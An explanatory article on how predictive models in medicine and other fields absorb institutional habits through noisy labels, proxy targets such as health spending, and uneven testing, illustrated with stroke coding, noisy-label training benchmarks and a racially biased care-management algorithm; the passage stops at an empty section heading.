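# How models learn institutional habits from noisy labels, proxy measurements and feedback loops

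## How an event becomes a training label

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called a model learns from past cases to predict one recorded value from others. Hospitals use such models to identify patients who may be seriously ill, banks to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers to sort job applications. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes further uses in criminal courts, schools and employment services.

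Most past cases used for training come from organisations that did the same work before anyone built a model. Hospital records, for example, contain doctors' decisions, and bank records contain those of loan officers. An *institutional habit* is any regular way these organisations decided, measured or recorded things, whether good or bad. A model trained on the records learns from the facts and the habits together, because the same columns reflect both.

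### From a numb arm to a diagnosis code

A stroke happens when part of the brain loses its blood supply, usually because a clot has blocked an artery. Suppose a sixty-year-old woman has one and wakes up with a numb arm. If she decides that she slept on it and stays at home, no hospital database will record the stroke. If she goes to an emergency department, a doctor decides whether a numb arm warrants a brain scan. If it does, somebody has to read the scan correctly and settle on a diagnosis, and then a clerk has to turn the doctor's notes into one of the standard codes that hospitals use for billing. When an analyst later searches the database for "all stroke patients", the results include only the people who got through every one of these steps.

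Patients drop out along the way, and researchers have counted how many at some of the steps. A meta-analysis of 23 studies with 15,721 patients, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, found that emergency departments missed about 9% of strokes and related events at the first visit. The estimates ran from 24% to 60% when the symptoms were vague (such as dizziness), brief or mild. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found that doctors in Florida were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in another patient, mostly because they tested Black patients less often. Philip and Ozkaya could count the misses because a stroke, unlike many conditions, can be identified in retrospect even after a wrong first diagnosis.

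Often nobody checks diagnosis codes against patients' records. Rema Padman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues built a stroke model from information that hospitals have on admission. Medical Xpress (2023) reported as a limitation that the team confirmed stroke cases by diagnosis codes alone, without reviewing the patients' records. Reading thousands of charts is expensive, so a team might understandably rely on the codes.

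This chain of events, decisions and recording steps is the *data-generating process*. The *target* is what we want to predict, here whether the woman is having a stroke. The *label* is the recorded value that the model trains on, here the presence of a stroke code. A *feature* is a recorded input that the model uses to predict, such as her age or last year's diagnoses. A stroke code is meant to record a stroke, so errors in this label are *label noise*. A *proxy* is a different, measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the target, such as health spending in place of health need.

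It isn't always obvious which variable to use as the label. In the lecture slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) asks what a model of acute coronary syndrome, in which blocked arteries reduce blood flow to the heart muscle, would predict. It might be troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from injured heart muscle, or ST-elevation, a shift in the trace of an electrocardiogram. Both are only indirect evidence of a blockage.

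Five letters keep these things apart:

- X is the set of features.
- Y is the true state: 1 if the person is ill, 0 if not.
- Ỹ ("Y-tilde") is the recorded label: 1 if the code is there, 0 if not.
- D is the institution's decision, for instance 1 if the doctor orders the scan.
- Z is whatever the staff saw but did not record, such as a slight droop at the corner of the mouth.

The decision D usually depends on both the recorded information X and the unrecorded information Z. A doctor may order a scan because she sees a patient's face drooping, but if the file doesn't mention the droop, an analyst who reads it later can't tell why the scan was ordered. D also affects what the recorded label Ỹ can be. If a bank refuses a loan, the repayment label is blank, but if a hospital doesn't order a scan, the label is usually 0, the same as for a patient whose scan was clear.

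### What the model estimates

Training adjusts the model to make its predictions as close as possible to the recorded labels in past cases, without using the true outcome Y. Under the usual measures of closeness, the best possible prediction is P(Ỹ = 1 | X), the probability of the recorded label given the features.

How far the two probabilities differ depends on the chain. Suppose that no healthy person ever gets the code. Then

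P(Ỹ = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) × s(X) × t(X) × c(X)

where s is the chance that an ill person seeks care, t the chance that an ill person who seeks care gets the test, and c the chance that an ill person who gets the test ends up with a diagnosis and a code. (Real emergency departments do produce false positives. The same meta-analysis gives a specificity of 93%, meaning that 7% of the patients without a stroke got a wrong positive diagnosis. Leaving them out keeps the arithmetic clean.)

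Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have an illness rate of 10%. The three chances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 in group A, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.95 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill and seek care | 900 | 600 |
| …and get the test | 720 | 300 |
| …and get the code | 684 | 285 |
| Recorded rate | 6.84% | 2.85% |

Every code in this example is correct, yet group A appears to have 2.4 times as much illness as group B. Care-seeking contributes a factor of 1.5 (0.9 against 0.6) and testing a factor of 1.6 (0.8 against 0.5). Coding loses 5% of the cases in both groups, which lowers both rates but doesn't change their ratio. A step that loses cases therefore does little harm to a ranking of patients as long as it loses the same share for everyone. The Florida finding gives a rough idea of how large a real gap might be. Suppose that emergency departments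 miss 9% of strokes in one group and 18% in another. They would then catch 91% and 82%, so equal illness would appear as a ratio of about 1.11. That is much smaller than 2.4, but it covers only people who had already reached a hospital.

More data does not correct this error. With 10,000 people in group A, the estimated rate will typically differ from 6.84% by about 0.25 percentage points, and with a million people by about 0.025. The larger sample brings the estimate closer to 6.84% and makes it less likely to fall near the true 10% by chance.

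*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) argues that human labelling errors don't fit the assumption of random mistakes well, and the hope that more data will make up for bad labels depends on that assumption. The paper treats each label as a measurement of a true value and splits its error into the difficulty of the item, the labeller's consistent tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue or distraction. Only the passing circumstances look much like random error. The evidence comes from people judging sentences, not from clinics, but clinical equivalents would be a stroke with odd symptoms, a doctor who rarely orders scans, and the last hour of a night shift.

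Adding features to a training set is no safer than adding examples. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that an additional feature can worsen a model's predictions of the true outcome when the model trains on a proxy for it, such as arrest in place of crime.

### The stroke model that found sinusitis

*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) presents a stroke model built to show the problem in real records, not to be deployed. The data covered roughly 200,000 visits to a hospital emergency department. The features were the patient's demographic details and any diagnoses in the electronic health record from the year before the visit, and the label was a stroke diagnosis in the week of the visit. The imagined use was triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency,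 where a good score would help because the first signs of a stroke can be subtle.

The model was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds the weights into a risk score, so anyone can see which features raise the score. A previous stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease ranked high, and neither would surprise a neurologist. But accidental injury, colonoscopy and sinusitis were also among the top predictors. In *On the Hazards of Proxies II*, a blog post for data scientists, Beer retells the study as a riddle, asking whether the model has uncovered risk factors that medicine had missed.

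The model had almost certainly identified people who use a lot of health care, who are more likely to have any diagnosis recorded, including stroke. In the formula above, a feature that raises s, t or c raises the probability of the recorded label, even if it has no bearing on the illness. A colonoscopy is often routine screening, so people who have one tend to have a doctor who suggests it and the time and money to go. Many people with sinusitis stay home, so a sinusitis code identifies someone who will see a doctor about a blocked nose. That person is also more likely to see a doctor about a numb arm, which others might wait out.

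The features have therefore gone through the same kind of recording process as the label. Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that in health data, unlike in other uses of machine learning, both the features and the label are measured imperfectly. An empty medical history can belong to a healthy person or to someone who has not seen a doctor in years, and the model receives the same row of zeros for each.

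This reading is uncertain. Everyone in the data had come to the emergency department at least once, which partly removes differences in whether people seek care at all. Patients could still differ in whether they came in with this particular symptom and in how thoroughly staff then examined them. Frequent visitors also come in with many minor complaints, which should lower their rate of strokes per visit. An injury could have a real connection to stroke, since a fall may be an early sign of one. The weights alone cannot separate the effect of biology from that of health care use. Still, health care use accounts for all three oddities, while a biological explanation for colonoscopy is hard to find, and age is an unlikely explanation because the model already had the demographic data.

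In triage, a patient with a long medical record would get a higher score than one with the same stroke who seldom sees a doctor, and the second patient would wait. Strokes in patients like the second were already the most likely to be missing from the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that a model can in this way reproduce existing errors of human judgment and even magnify them.

### Why a test on held-out records does not help

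In Beer's version of the story the performance figures look great, as one would expect. The standard check on a model is to set some of the records aside, train on the rest, and compare the model's predictions with the labels for the records set aside. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it cannot catch a fault in the labels, because the records set aside went through the same waiting rooms, doctors and billing clerks as the rest.

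Suppose a model trained on the records knows only whether a person belongs to group A or group B. It assigns 6.84% to everyone in A and 2.85% to everyone in B, and both figures will be right on held-out records. A common further test draws one person with the code and one without, and counts how often the first has the higher score, with ties worth a half. With groups of equal size, the model gets 61%, which could be mistaken for modest skill at predicting illness, since guessing would get 50%. When the same test uses true illness instead of the code, the model gets exactly 50%, because illness is equally common in both groups. Its apparent skill came entirely from predicting who seeks care and gets the test.

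A team that picks its model by performance on held-out records can also reject a better one. Suppose a second model gives everybody the correct estimate of 10%. On held-out records, its average squared error (lower is better) is 0.0488, against 0.0457 for the model trained on the records. Measured against true illness, the second model is more accurate, with an error of 0.0900 against 0.0931.

Some patients labelled 0 in the test set are ill but were never tested, and this causes much of the trouble. *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer's later work on heart attacks, found that doctors leave some high-risk patients untested and that these patients go on to suffer harm. If such a patient's label stays at 0, a model's correct flag counts as an error. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured labels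 as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

Models that perform well in the setting where they were developed sometimes fail elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an external validation, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Faulty labels may be the cause, but a new hospital also has different patients and routines. Validation at a new hospital can also miss faulty labels. If staff there test and code in the same uneven way, the hospital's records will share the errors the model learned, and the two will agree. Checking the labels requires a measurement of Y that does not depend on the steps in doubt, such as the retrospective evidence of stroke in Florida.

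Uneven testing is only one of the ways in which an organisation's habits can get into a model. The main ones enter at different points of the chain:

| Mechanism | What happens | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | The recorded label differs from the true state it claims to record | Any step from seeking care to coding |
| Proxy | A convenient quantity, such as spending, replaces the target | The choice of label |
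| Workflow trace | Staff routines leave a pattern in the inputs, such as the hour of a test order | The recording of features |
| Selective labels | Outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision | The decision D |
| Amplification | A disparity or error is larger in the model's decisions than in the decisions it learned from | Training, and the step from prediction to decision |
| Feedback loop | The model's outputs change the data for its next round of training | After deployment, back at the start of the chain |

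## Errors in recorded labels

Real records contain missed cases and also false positives, which the stroke example left out. Two rates describe these errors. The *miss rate* m is the share of ill people recorded as 0, including those nobody tested. The *false-positive rate* f is the share of healthy people recorded as 1. Proxies, such as health spending, are a separate problem.

### Three kinds of label noise

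How much harm label noise does depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many. Researchers usually distinguish three cases:

- *Uniform noise*: m and f are equal, and the same for everybody. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, give the example of a screening test with a fixed failure rate, such as a rapid COVID test.
- *Class-dependent noise*: m and f can differ, but all ill people share one miss rate and all healthy people share one false-positive rate. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, describe people who label photographs and mistake wolves for huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background.
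- *Instance-dependent noise*: the rates vary with the person or item. A blurry X-ray is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

Nagaraj and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which error rates differ between groups of people. The Florida emergency departments fit this case because they missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients.

### What the noise does to a prediction

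Take a person whose true probability of illness, given the features, is p. The record can end up with a 1 in two ways. Either the person is ill and the record catches it, which has probability (1 − m)p, or the person is healthy and gets the code by mistake, which has probability f(1 − p). Adding the two gives

P(Ỹ = 1 | X) = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − m − f)p

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this for rates that vary from person to person, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the version with constant rates. When f = 0, the formula becomes the earlier stroke formula, where 1 − m was the product of the chances of seeking care, getting the test and getting the code. The sum m + f has to stay below 1, because at 1 the recorded probability is the same whatever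 p is, and the label holds no information about p.

Under uniform noise, m and f both equal some rate r, and the formula becomes r + (1 − 2r)p. A true probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any r. With r = 0.2, a true 0.7 becomes 0.62 and a true 0.3 becomes 0.38. As long as r is below 0.5, every probability stays on the same side of 0.5, so a model that predicts "ill" above 0.5 makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels.

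Uniform noise also preserves the ranking of models by accuracy, as Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*. With r = 0.2, a model that is wrong about 10% of people disagrees with 26% of the labels, and one that is wrong about 20% disagrees with 32%. The better model still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six. When noise is uniform, more data can make up for the bad labels by making this smaller gap detectable.

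Menon and colleagues show that uniform noise leaves only the 50% threshold unchanged, and few hospitals would wait for a 50% chance of stroke before ordering a scan. Suppose a hospital scans everyone above 10% and the uniform noise rate is also 10%. The recorded probability then can't fall below 10%, so practically everyone qualifies, including people with almost no risk. To match a true threshold of 10%, the hospital would have to set the threshold for the recorded probability at 18%. The formula also describes the best possible prediction, which a simple model may not reach. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, in which even uniform noise reduced linear models trained with common methods to something like random guessing.

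Class-dependent noise moves the decision boundary. If m is the share of sick patients recorded as healthy and f is the share of healthy patients recorded as sick, the recorded probability reaches 0.5 when the true probability is p = (0.5 − f) / (1 − m − f). If m is 0.4 and f is 0.02, that is 0.48 / 0.58, or about 0.83. A patient with a true risk of 80% gets a score of 0.484, so a model with a 50% cutoff classifies her as healthy. The ranking is still correct because the recorded probability rises with true risk in the same way for every patient. A clinic that calls in the hundred patients with the highest scores would call the same hundred as it would without the noise.

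When the rates vary from person to person, each person has a different line, and the ranking can go wrong too. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.02 for both of these patients, but the second has symptoms that doctors often overlook:

| | True risk | Miss rate | Recorded probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.46 |
| Patient B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.7 = 0.426 |

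Patient B is more likely to be ill but gets the lower score. With A's miss rate, B would have scored 0.636. B scores below A once B's miss rate passes about 35%, which is well within the 24% to 60% range the meta-analysis gave for strokes with vague, brief or mild symptoms.

Menon and colleagues prove that error rates can vary between people without changing how those people rank by risk if three conditions hold: the error rates depend on a person only through their true risk, they are highest for people whose risk is near 50%, and the miss rate minus the false-positive rate does not grow with risk. These conditions describe a careful labeller who errs mostly on hard cases reasonably well, but they poorly describe errors that depend on which hospital the patient went to.

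### Why institutional errors are seldom uniform

Label errors in an organisation's records are unlikely to be uniform noise, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong. Organisations issue guidelines so that staff treat similar cases alike, which also leads staff to make similar mistakes on them. If a guideline reserves brain scans for patients with a drooping face, a weak arm or slurred speech, doctors who follow it will miss strokes in patients whose only symptom is dizziness.

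Financial incentives can bias errors in one direction. A hospital that earns more for a severe diagnosis than a mild one has a reason to code borderline patients as severe, which raises f for those patients. Where a diagnosis brings no extra payment, staff have little reason to look for a missing code, so m rises. The size of these effects will differ between payment systems, and we can infer only their direction from the incentives.

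Coding conventions can also introduce errors into labels unintentionally. CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, has training labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) follows standard practice by counting a condition as absent when the report was uncertain about it. In the test set, which eight radiologists labelled separately, "uncertain but likely" counts as present. A radiologist who tends to hedge will therefore produce more "absent" labels in the training data than a blunter colleague reading the same X-rays.

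Label errors made in haste are the closest to random, but the patients who come during a hospital's busy hours are not a random sample of all its patients. If people who cannot leave work during the day come in the evening, and the evening shift is short of staff, these errors will mostly be in their records.

### Training methods that try to discount bad labels

Much of the research on noisy labels aims to reduce the influence of wrong labels on training. Neural networks usually fit correct labels before they memorise incorrect ones, so one family of methods treats labels that are hard to fit early in training (those with a high "loss") as suspect. Co-teaching trains two networks side by side, each on the examples that the other fits most easily. DivideMix sorts the examples by loss, removes the suspect labels, and replaces them with the networks' predictions. SCE instead changes the loss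 so that labels contradicting the model's predictions have less influence.

These methods can work well on artificial noise. Ma and colleagues tested ten of them on seven sets of medical images, using the same network design throughout and running each experiment three times. One set had 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. With image-dependent errors in about half the labels, plain training reached 76.3% accuracy and Co-teaching reached 89.6%. Co-teaching had an advantage because the benchmark supplied the share of wrong labels, which the method needs to know in advance.

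The results on real errors were much worse. DRTiD has 3,100 retinal photographs from community screening for diabetic eye disease. Community health workers labeled the training images, and an expert consensus provided the correct labels for testing. Kaggle DR+ also contains retinal photographs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, at the point in training where the model did best on a noisy validation set. This accuracy is roughly what a hospital without clean labels could achieve.

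| | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 59.4 | 67.2 | 34.3 |
| SCE | 55.1 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
| Co-teaching | 36.9 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| DISC | 44.3 | 53.9 | 33.6 |
| DivideMix | 52.7 | 67.4 | 33.6 |

On DRTiD all ten methods did worse than plain training, and on Kaggle DR+ eight of them did. On CheXpert six did better, though plain training scored low there. If training runs to the end, however, plain training on DRTiD drops to 46.4%, presumably because the network has started to memorise the label errors, while SCE holds at 56.0%. SCE doesn't replace better labels, but it is useful to a team that doesn't know when to stop training.

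The failures were also uneven across classes. On a set of skin images with 20% artificial noise, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training, then scored zero on both. A network fits rare conditions slowly because it has seen few examples of them, so a method that filters by loss has trouble distinguishing their correct labels from wrong ones. On DRTiD, DISC (a relative of DivideMix) recognised normal eyes well but had almost no accuracy on any of the four grades of disease, which is a serious failure for a screening programme.

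In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) isolate degraded inputs as another cause of label errors. They degraded inputs in known ways, such as blur, static or missing values, and had a pool of four or five trained classifiers label the degraded versions. This gave 90 settings across small photographs, handwritten digits and census-style records. The training experiments used only the photographs, and each label was the answer of one classifier picked at random. They compared the results with those from an older benchmark, in which unreliable classifiers label undamaged photographs.

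The two benchmarks gave similar results at noise rates of 10% to 20% but different results at about 48%. On the older benchmark, plain training reached 63.3% and Co-teaching 65.8%. The other benchmark used labels from photographs full of static and had almost the same noise rate, 49.2%. Plain training still reached 60.6% there when it trained on the clean photographs, while Co-teaching fell to 44.9% and DivideMix to 45.8%.

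The reason seems to be that the errors were concentrated in one class. The classifiers labelled so many noisy pictures "frog" that the class's share of the labels rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label were frogs. A mistake this consistent is easy to learn, so it gets a low loss and passes for a correct label. A hospital could produce the same pattern with a catch-all diagnosis that staff enter whenever they are unsure, though this is only an analogy, since the labellers here were classifiers and the pictures were of animals and vehicles.

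### Why more annotators may not help

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that taking the majority vote or the average of several people's labels does not, in general, remove the bias. If three doctors each miss 30% of ill patients, the average of their labels also misses 30%, because the central formula applies to each doctor and averaging three copies of it gives the same formula.

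A vote changes the error rates but need not bring them to zero. If the three doctors make their errors independently, the majority misses a patient when at least two of them do, which happens 21.6% of the time, compared with 30% for one doctor. But if each doctor misses 60%, the top of the meta-analysis's range, the majority does worse than one doctor, missing 64.8%. Hanada and Futami prove that, when error rates are constant within each class, any fixed average or vote again gives a straight line in p. The line matches the truth at every level of risk only if the panel as a whole never errs. Collecting more patients doesn't help, because the panel makes errors on the new ones at the same rates.

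A majority vote approaches the truth as the number of annotators grows, provided they err independently and each is right more often than wrong about both the ill and the healthy. In some of Hanada and Futami's simulations, a plain vote among three annotators with fairly low error rates came close to their corrected method. But colleagues who trained together and follow the same guideline are not independent. If they all overlook the same patients, their vote is no more accurate than one colleague's opinion.

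Agreement with annotators can even be the wrong thing to improve. Hanada and Futami took photographs that three people each had labelled, reduced the labels to "animal" or "vehicle", and adjusted a model's probabilities to match the average answer. The typical gap between the model and the annotators fell from 2.8 percentage points to 0.45, while the gap between the model and the reference labels grew. They ran a similar test on US mortgage data with simulated annotators. There the gap from the original labels rose from 6.4 points to 11.4 after adjustment to the averaged answers, and fell to 0.8 when they first corrected for the annotators' error rates. (The simulated errors were class-dependent, as the correction assumes, so 0.8 is close to a best case.)

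### Estimating the error rates

The correction works by running the central formula backwards:

p = (recorded probability − f) / (1 − m − f)

For patient B this gives (0.426 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 0.7, which is right, but the calculation requires B's own miss rate. If the analyst knows only that the miss rate averages 0.25 over the two patients, the formula gives 0.60 for A and 0.56 for B, which is still the wrong order. Using the same pair of error rates for everyone can correct the overall level of the scores, but it can't correct their ranking.

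Working out m and f requires information from outside a single set of noisy labels. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) shows that different combinations of error rates and true distributions can produce identical data. For instance, a recorded illness rate of 6.84% fits both a true rate of 10% with about a third of the cases missing and a true rate of 6.84% with none missing.

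Repeated labels are one way to estimate annotators' error rates. With three or more annotators per case, a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 does this from how often the annotators agree. With only two annotators, Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs two groups of patients with different illness rates. As Hanada and Futami set out, both methods assume that each annotator's error rates are constant within a class and that, among cases with the same true state, one annotator's error doesn't make another's more likely. The analyst must also assume that at least one annotator gives positive answers more often for ill people than for healthy ones. Otherwise, the estimates could swap "ill" and "healthy".

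Hospital records fit these assumptions poorly, except perhaps the last. A second doctor often reads the first one's note before forming an opinion. In the extreme case where three doctors always give the same answer, the method estimates an error rate of zero for each, even if all three miss half the strokes.

Another option is to pay experts to check a small sample. Zhu and colleagues use such a sample to estimate m and f, and the large noisy dataset to estimate the recorded probability. A true probability of 0.5 corresponds to a recorded one of 0.5 − (m − f)/2, so each person's cutoff depends on their own m and f. Patient B's recorded probability of 0.426 is above B's cutoff of 0.31, so B gets the label "ill". Patient A's recorded probability equals A's cutoff of 0.46. Cases this close to the cutoff go to an expert or receive a provisional label, because the estimates of m and f are uncertain.

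This can repair a reversed ranking, since the rates may vary with the person, but a small sample has to show how they vary and include the kinds of people whom the records get wrong. Zhu and colleagues mention banks, where investigators verify a small fraction of automated fraud alerts. Those checks show how many alerts are false, but they don't cover frauds that never set off an alert, so they leave m unknown. An audit meant to find missed cases has to include some files that nobody flagged for checking.

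Even when we know the error rates exactly, individuals are still subject to what Nagaraj and colleagues call a "lottery of mistakes". Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the test misses 10 of them but makes no other errors. Then 910 people have a negative result and 10 of those results are wrong, but we can't tell from the data which 10. Nagaraj and colleagues propose generating many plausible versions of the corrected labels, training a model on each, and flagging the people for whom the predictions are often wrong, so that a doctor can retest them or ignore the score. The method assumes that the analyst has described the noise correctly and that every label is more likely right than wrong. The second assumption is false for stroke patients from a group in which doctors miss 60% of strokes, because their labels are more likely wrong than right.

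## Proxies: predicting what was measured in place of what matters

When a hospital misses a stroke, its diagnosis codes record the right thing, illness, but record it incorrectly. A hospital bill can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how ill the patient is, because it records spending. Checking accurate bills more carefully wouldn't help, because any mistake lies in using spending as a proxy for health.

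People use proxies because the target is often hard to measure or missing from the database. An employer who wants to predict job performance may have only records of past job offers, and a police force that wants to predict crime may have only records of arrests. Health spending is an especially tempting proxy because insurers record it for every patient in the same unit, and sicker people cost more on average.

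### When a proxy does harm

A proxy can be useful without equalling the target. If every chronic condition cost 1,000 dollars a year to treat for every patient, ranking patients by spending would give the same order as ranking them by number of conditions. Random variation in the bills would make the ranking less accurate without favouring any group. A proxy does harm when its relation to the target differs between groups or changes over time.

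Suppose care costs 1,000 dollars per condition in group A but only 800 in group B, whose members live far from specialists and skip some appointments. Even if a model predicts everyone's spending perfectly, a prediction of 4,000 dollars corresponds to four conditions in group A and five in group B. A programme that admits patients at 4,000 dollars will accept an A patient with four conditions but reject a B patient with four, because the B patient's predicted spending is only 3,200. More generally, if care costs k dollars per condition, predicted spending of r dollars corresponds to r/k conditions, so B patients have 25% more conditions than A patients at any given level of predicted spending.

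Predicting spending more accurately can make this worse. If the two groups are alike in size and health, a cruder model that uses only the number of conditions each patient has will learn the average of 900 dollars per condition. It will predict too little spending for group A and too much for group B, but it will rank everyone correctly by need. Adding last year's bills as a feature improves the spending predictions but worsens the ranking by need. This happens even if the model isn't given group membership, because the bills already reflect it. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel described the same effect of adding features to a model trained on arrests.

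A change in costs over time can do similar damage. Suppose a new drug raises the yearly cost of treating arthritis from 1,000 to 3,000 dollars. After training on the new bills, the model gives a group A patient with arthritis and one other condition a score of 4,000, the same as a group A patient with four conditions but no arthritis.

### An algorithm that predicted spending

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in a commercial product that hospitals across the United States used to help choose patients for "high-risk care management". This gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so hospitals try to give them to the patients with the greatest needs, because they assume these patients will benefit most. By industry estimates,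 health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

The data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured, at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending for the next year from one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

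The score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure that was 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, that was 0.6 percentage points higher.

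The explanation is lower spending on Black patients, who cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The reasons for the lower spending are less clear. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and child care may keep poorer patients from appointments, and that low trust or doctors' prejudice may also reduce care. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Any of these causes would lower a patient's costs and therefore the score.

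To measure the effect of the gap, the team simulated its removal. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which could not have been known in advance, so 46.5% is a better measure of the disparity than of what a new algorithm could achieve.

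### Trying other labels

The team then trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3% of the patients the team had kept out of training.

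| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illness they capture, but the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A team that compared only the models' predictive accuracy could easily have treated the choice of label as a technical detail.

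The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and they planned to include the improvements in a future version.

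The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that Optum was working with the researchers on the problem. Mullainathan, a co-author of the study, expected other companies' algorithms to have the same flaw.

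Later work has shown that giving the model a patient's race would not have fixed the problem. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained two spending models, one without race and one with it, on a synthetic copy of the hospital's data that the original team had released. Adding race made Black and White patients' spending equal at the 55th percentile of the score, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions, because a model given race can predict Black patients' lower spending more accurately.

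### Asking patients about their pain

A different label led to a medical finding about knee osteoarthritis, a painful joint disease. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade doesn't measure.

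A model trained only to reproduce the grades would miss whatever they miss. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain reports from their X-rays. They also had it predict radiologists' grades and other findings, a secondary task meant to steer it towards medically relevant features. The training data had 25,049 observations from 2,877 people, and the test data had 11,320 from another 1,295.

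On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than that of other patients. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. This suggests that X-rays contain signs of painful disease that the grade leaves out. Even the network's score, however, accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade.

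The reduction in the racial gap also depended on which patients were in the training data. Networks trained on a mixed group reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average, while a network trained on the same number of observations but no Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much. In a simulation, using the network's score in place of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether those patients would benefit from surgery.

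A later experiment on the same X-ray collection is a reason for caution. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, which a knee X-ray cannot plausibly show. Medical Independent (2025) reports scores of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would score 0.5. The networks presumably used shortcuts, such as differences between X-ray machines that happened to correlate with differences between patients.

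The pain network could also have used shortcuts. Its score still predicted pain after the researchers adjusted for race, income and education, and, separately, for recruitment site, weight and other factors. When they trained networks on data from four of the five recruitment sites and tested them on the fifth, the networks reduced the racial gap by 31% on average, compared with 7% for the grade. A shortcut specific to one site is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used.

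### When the decision changes the proxy

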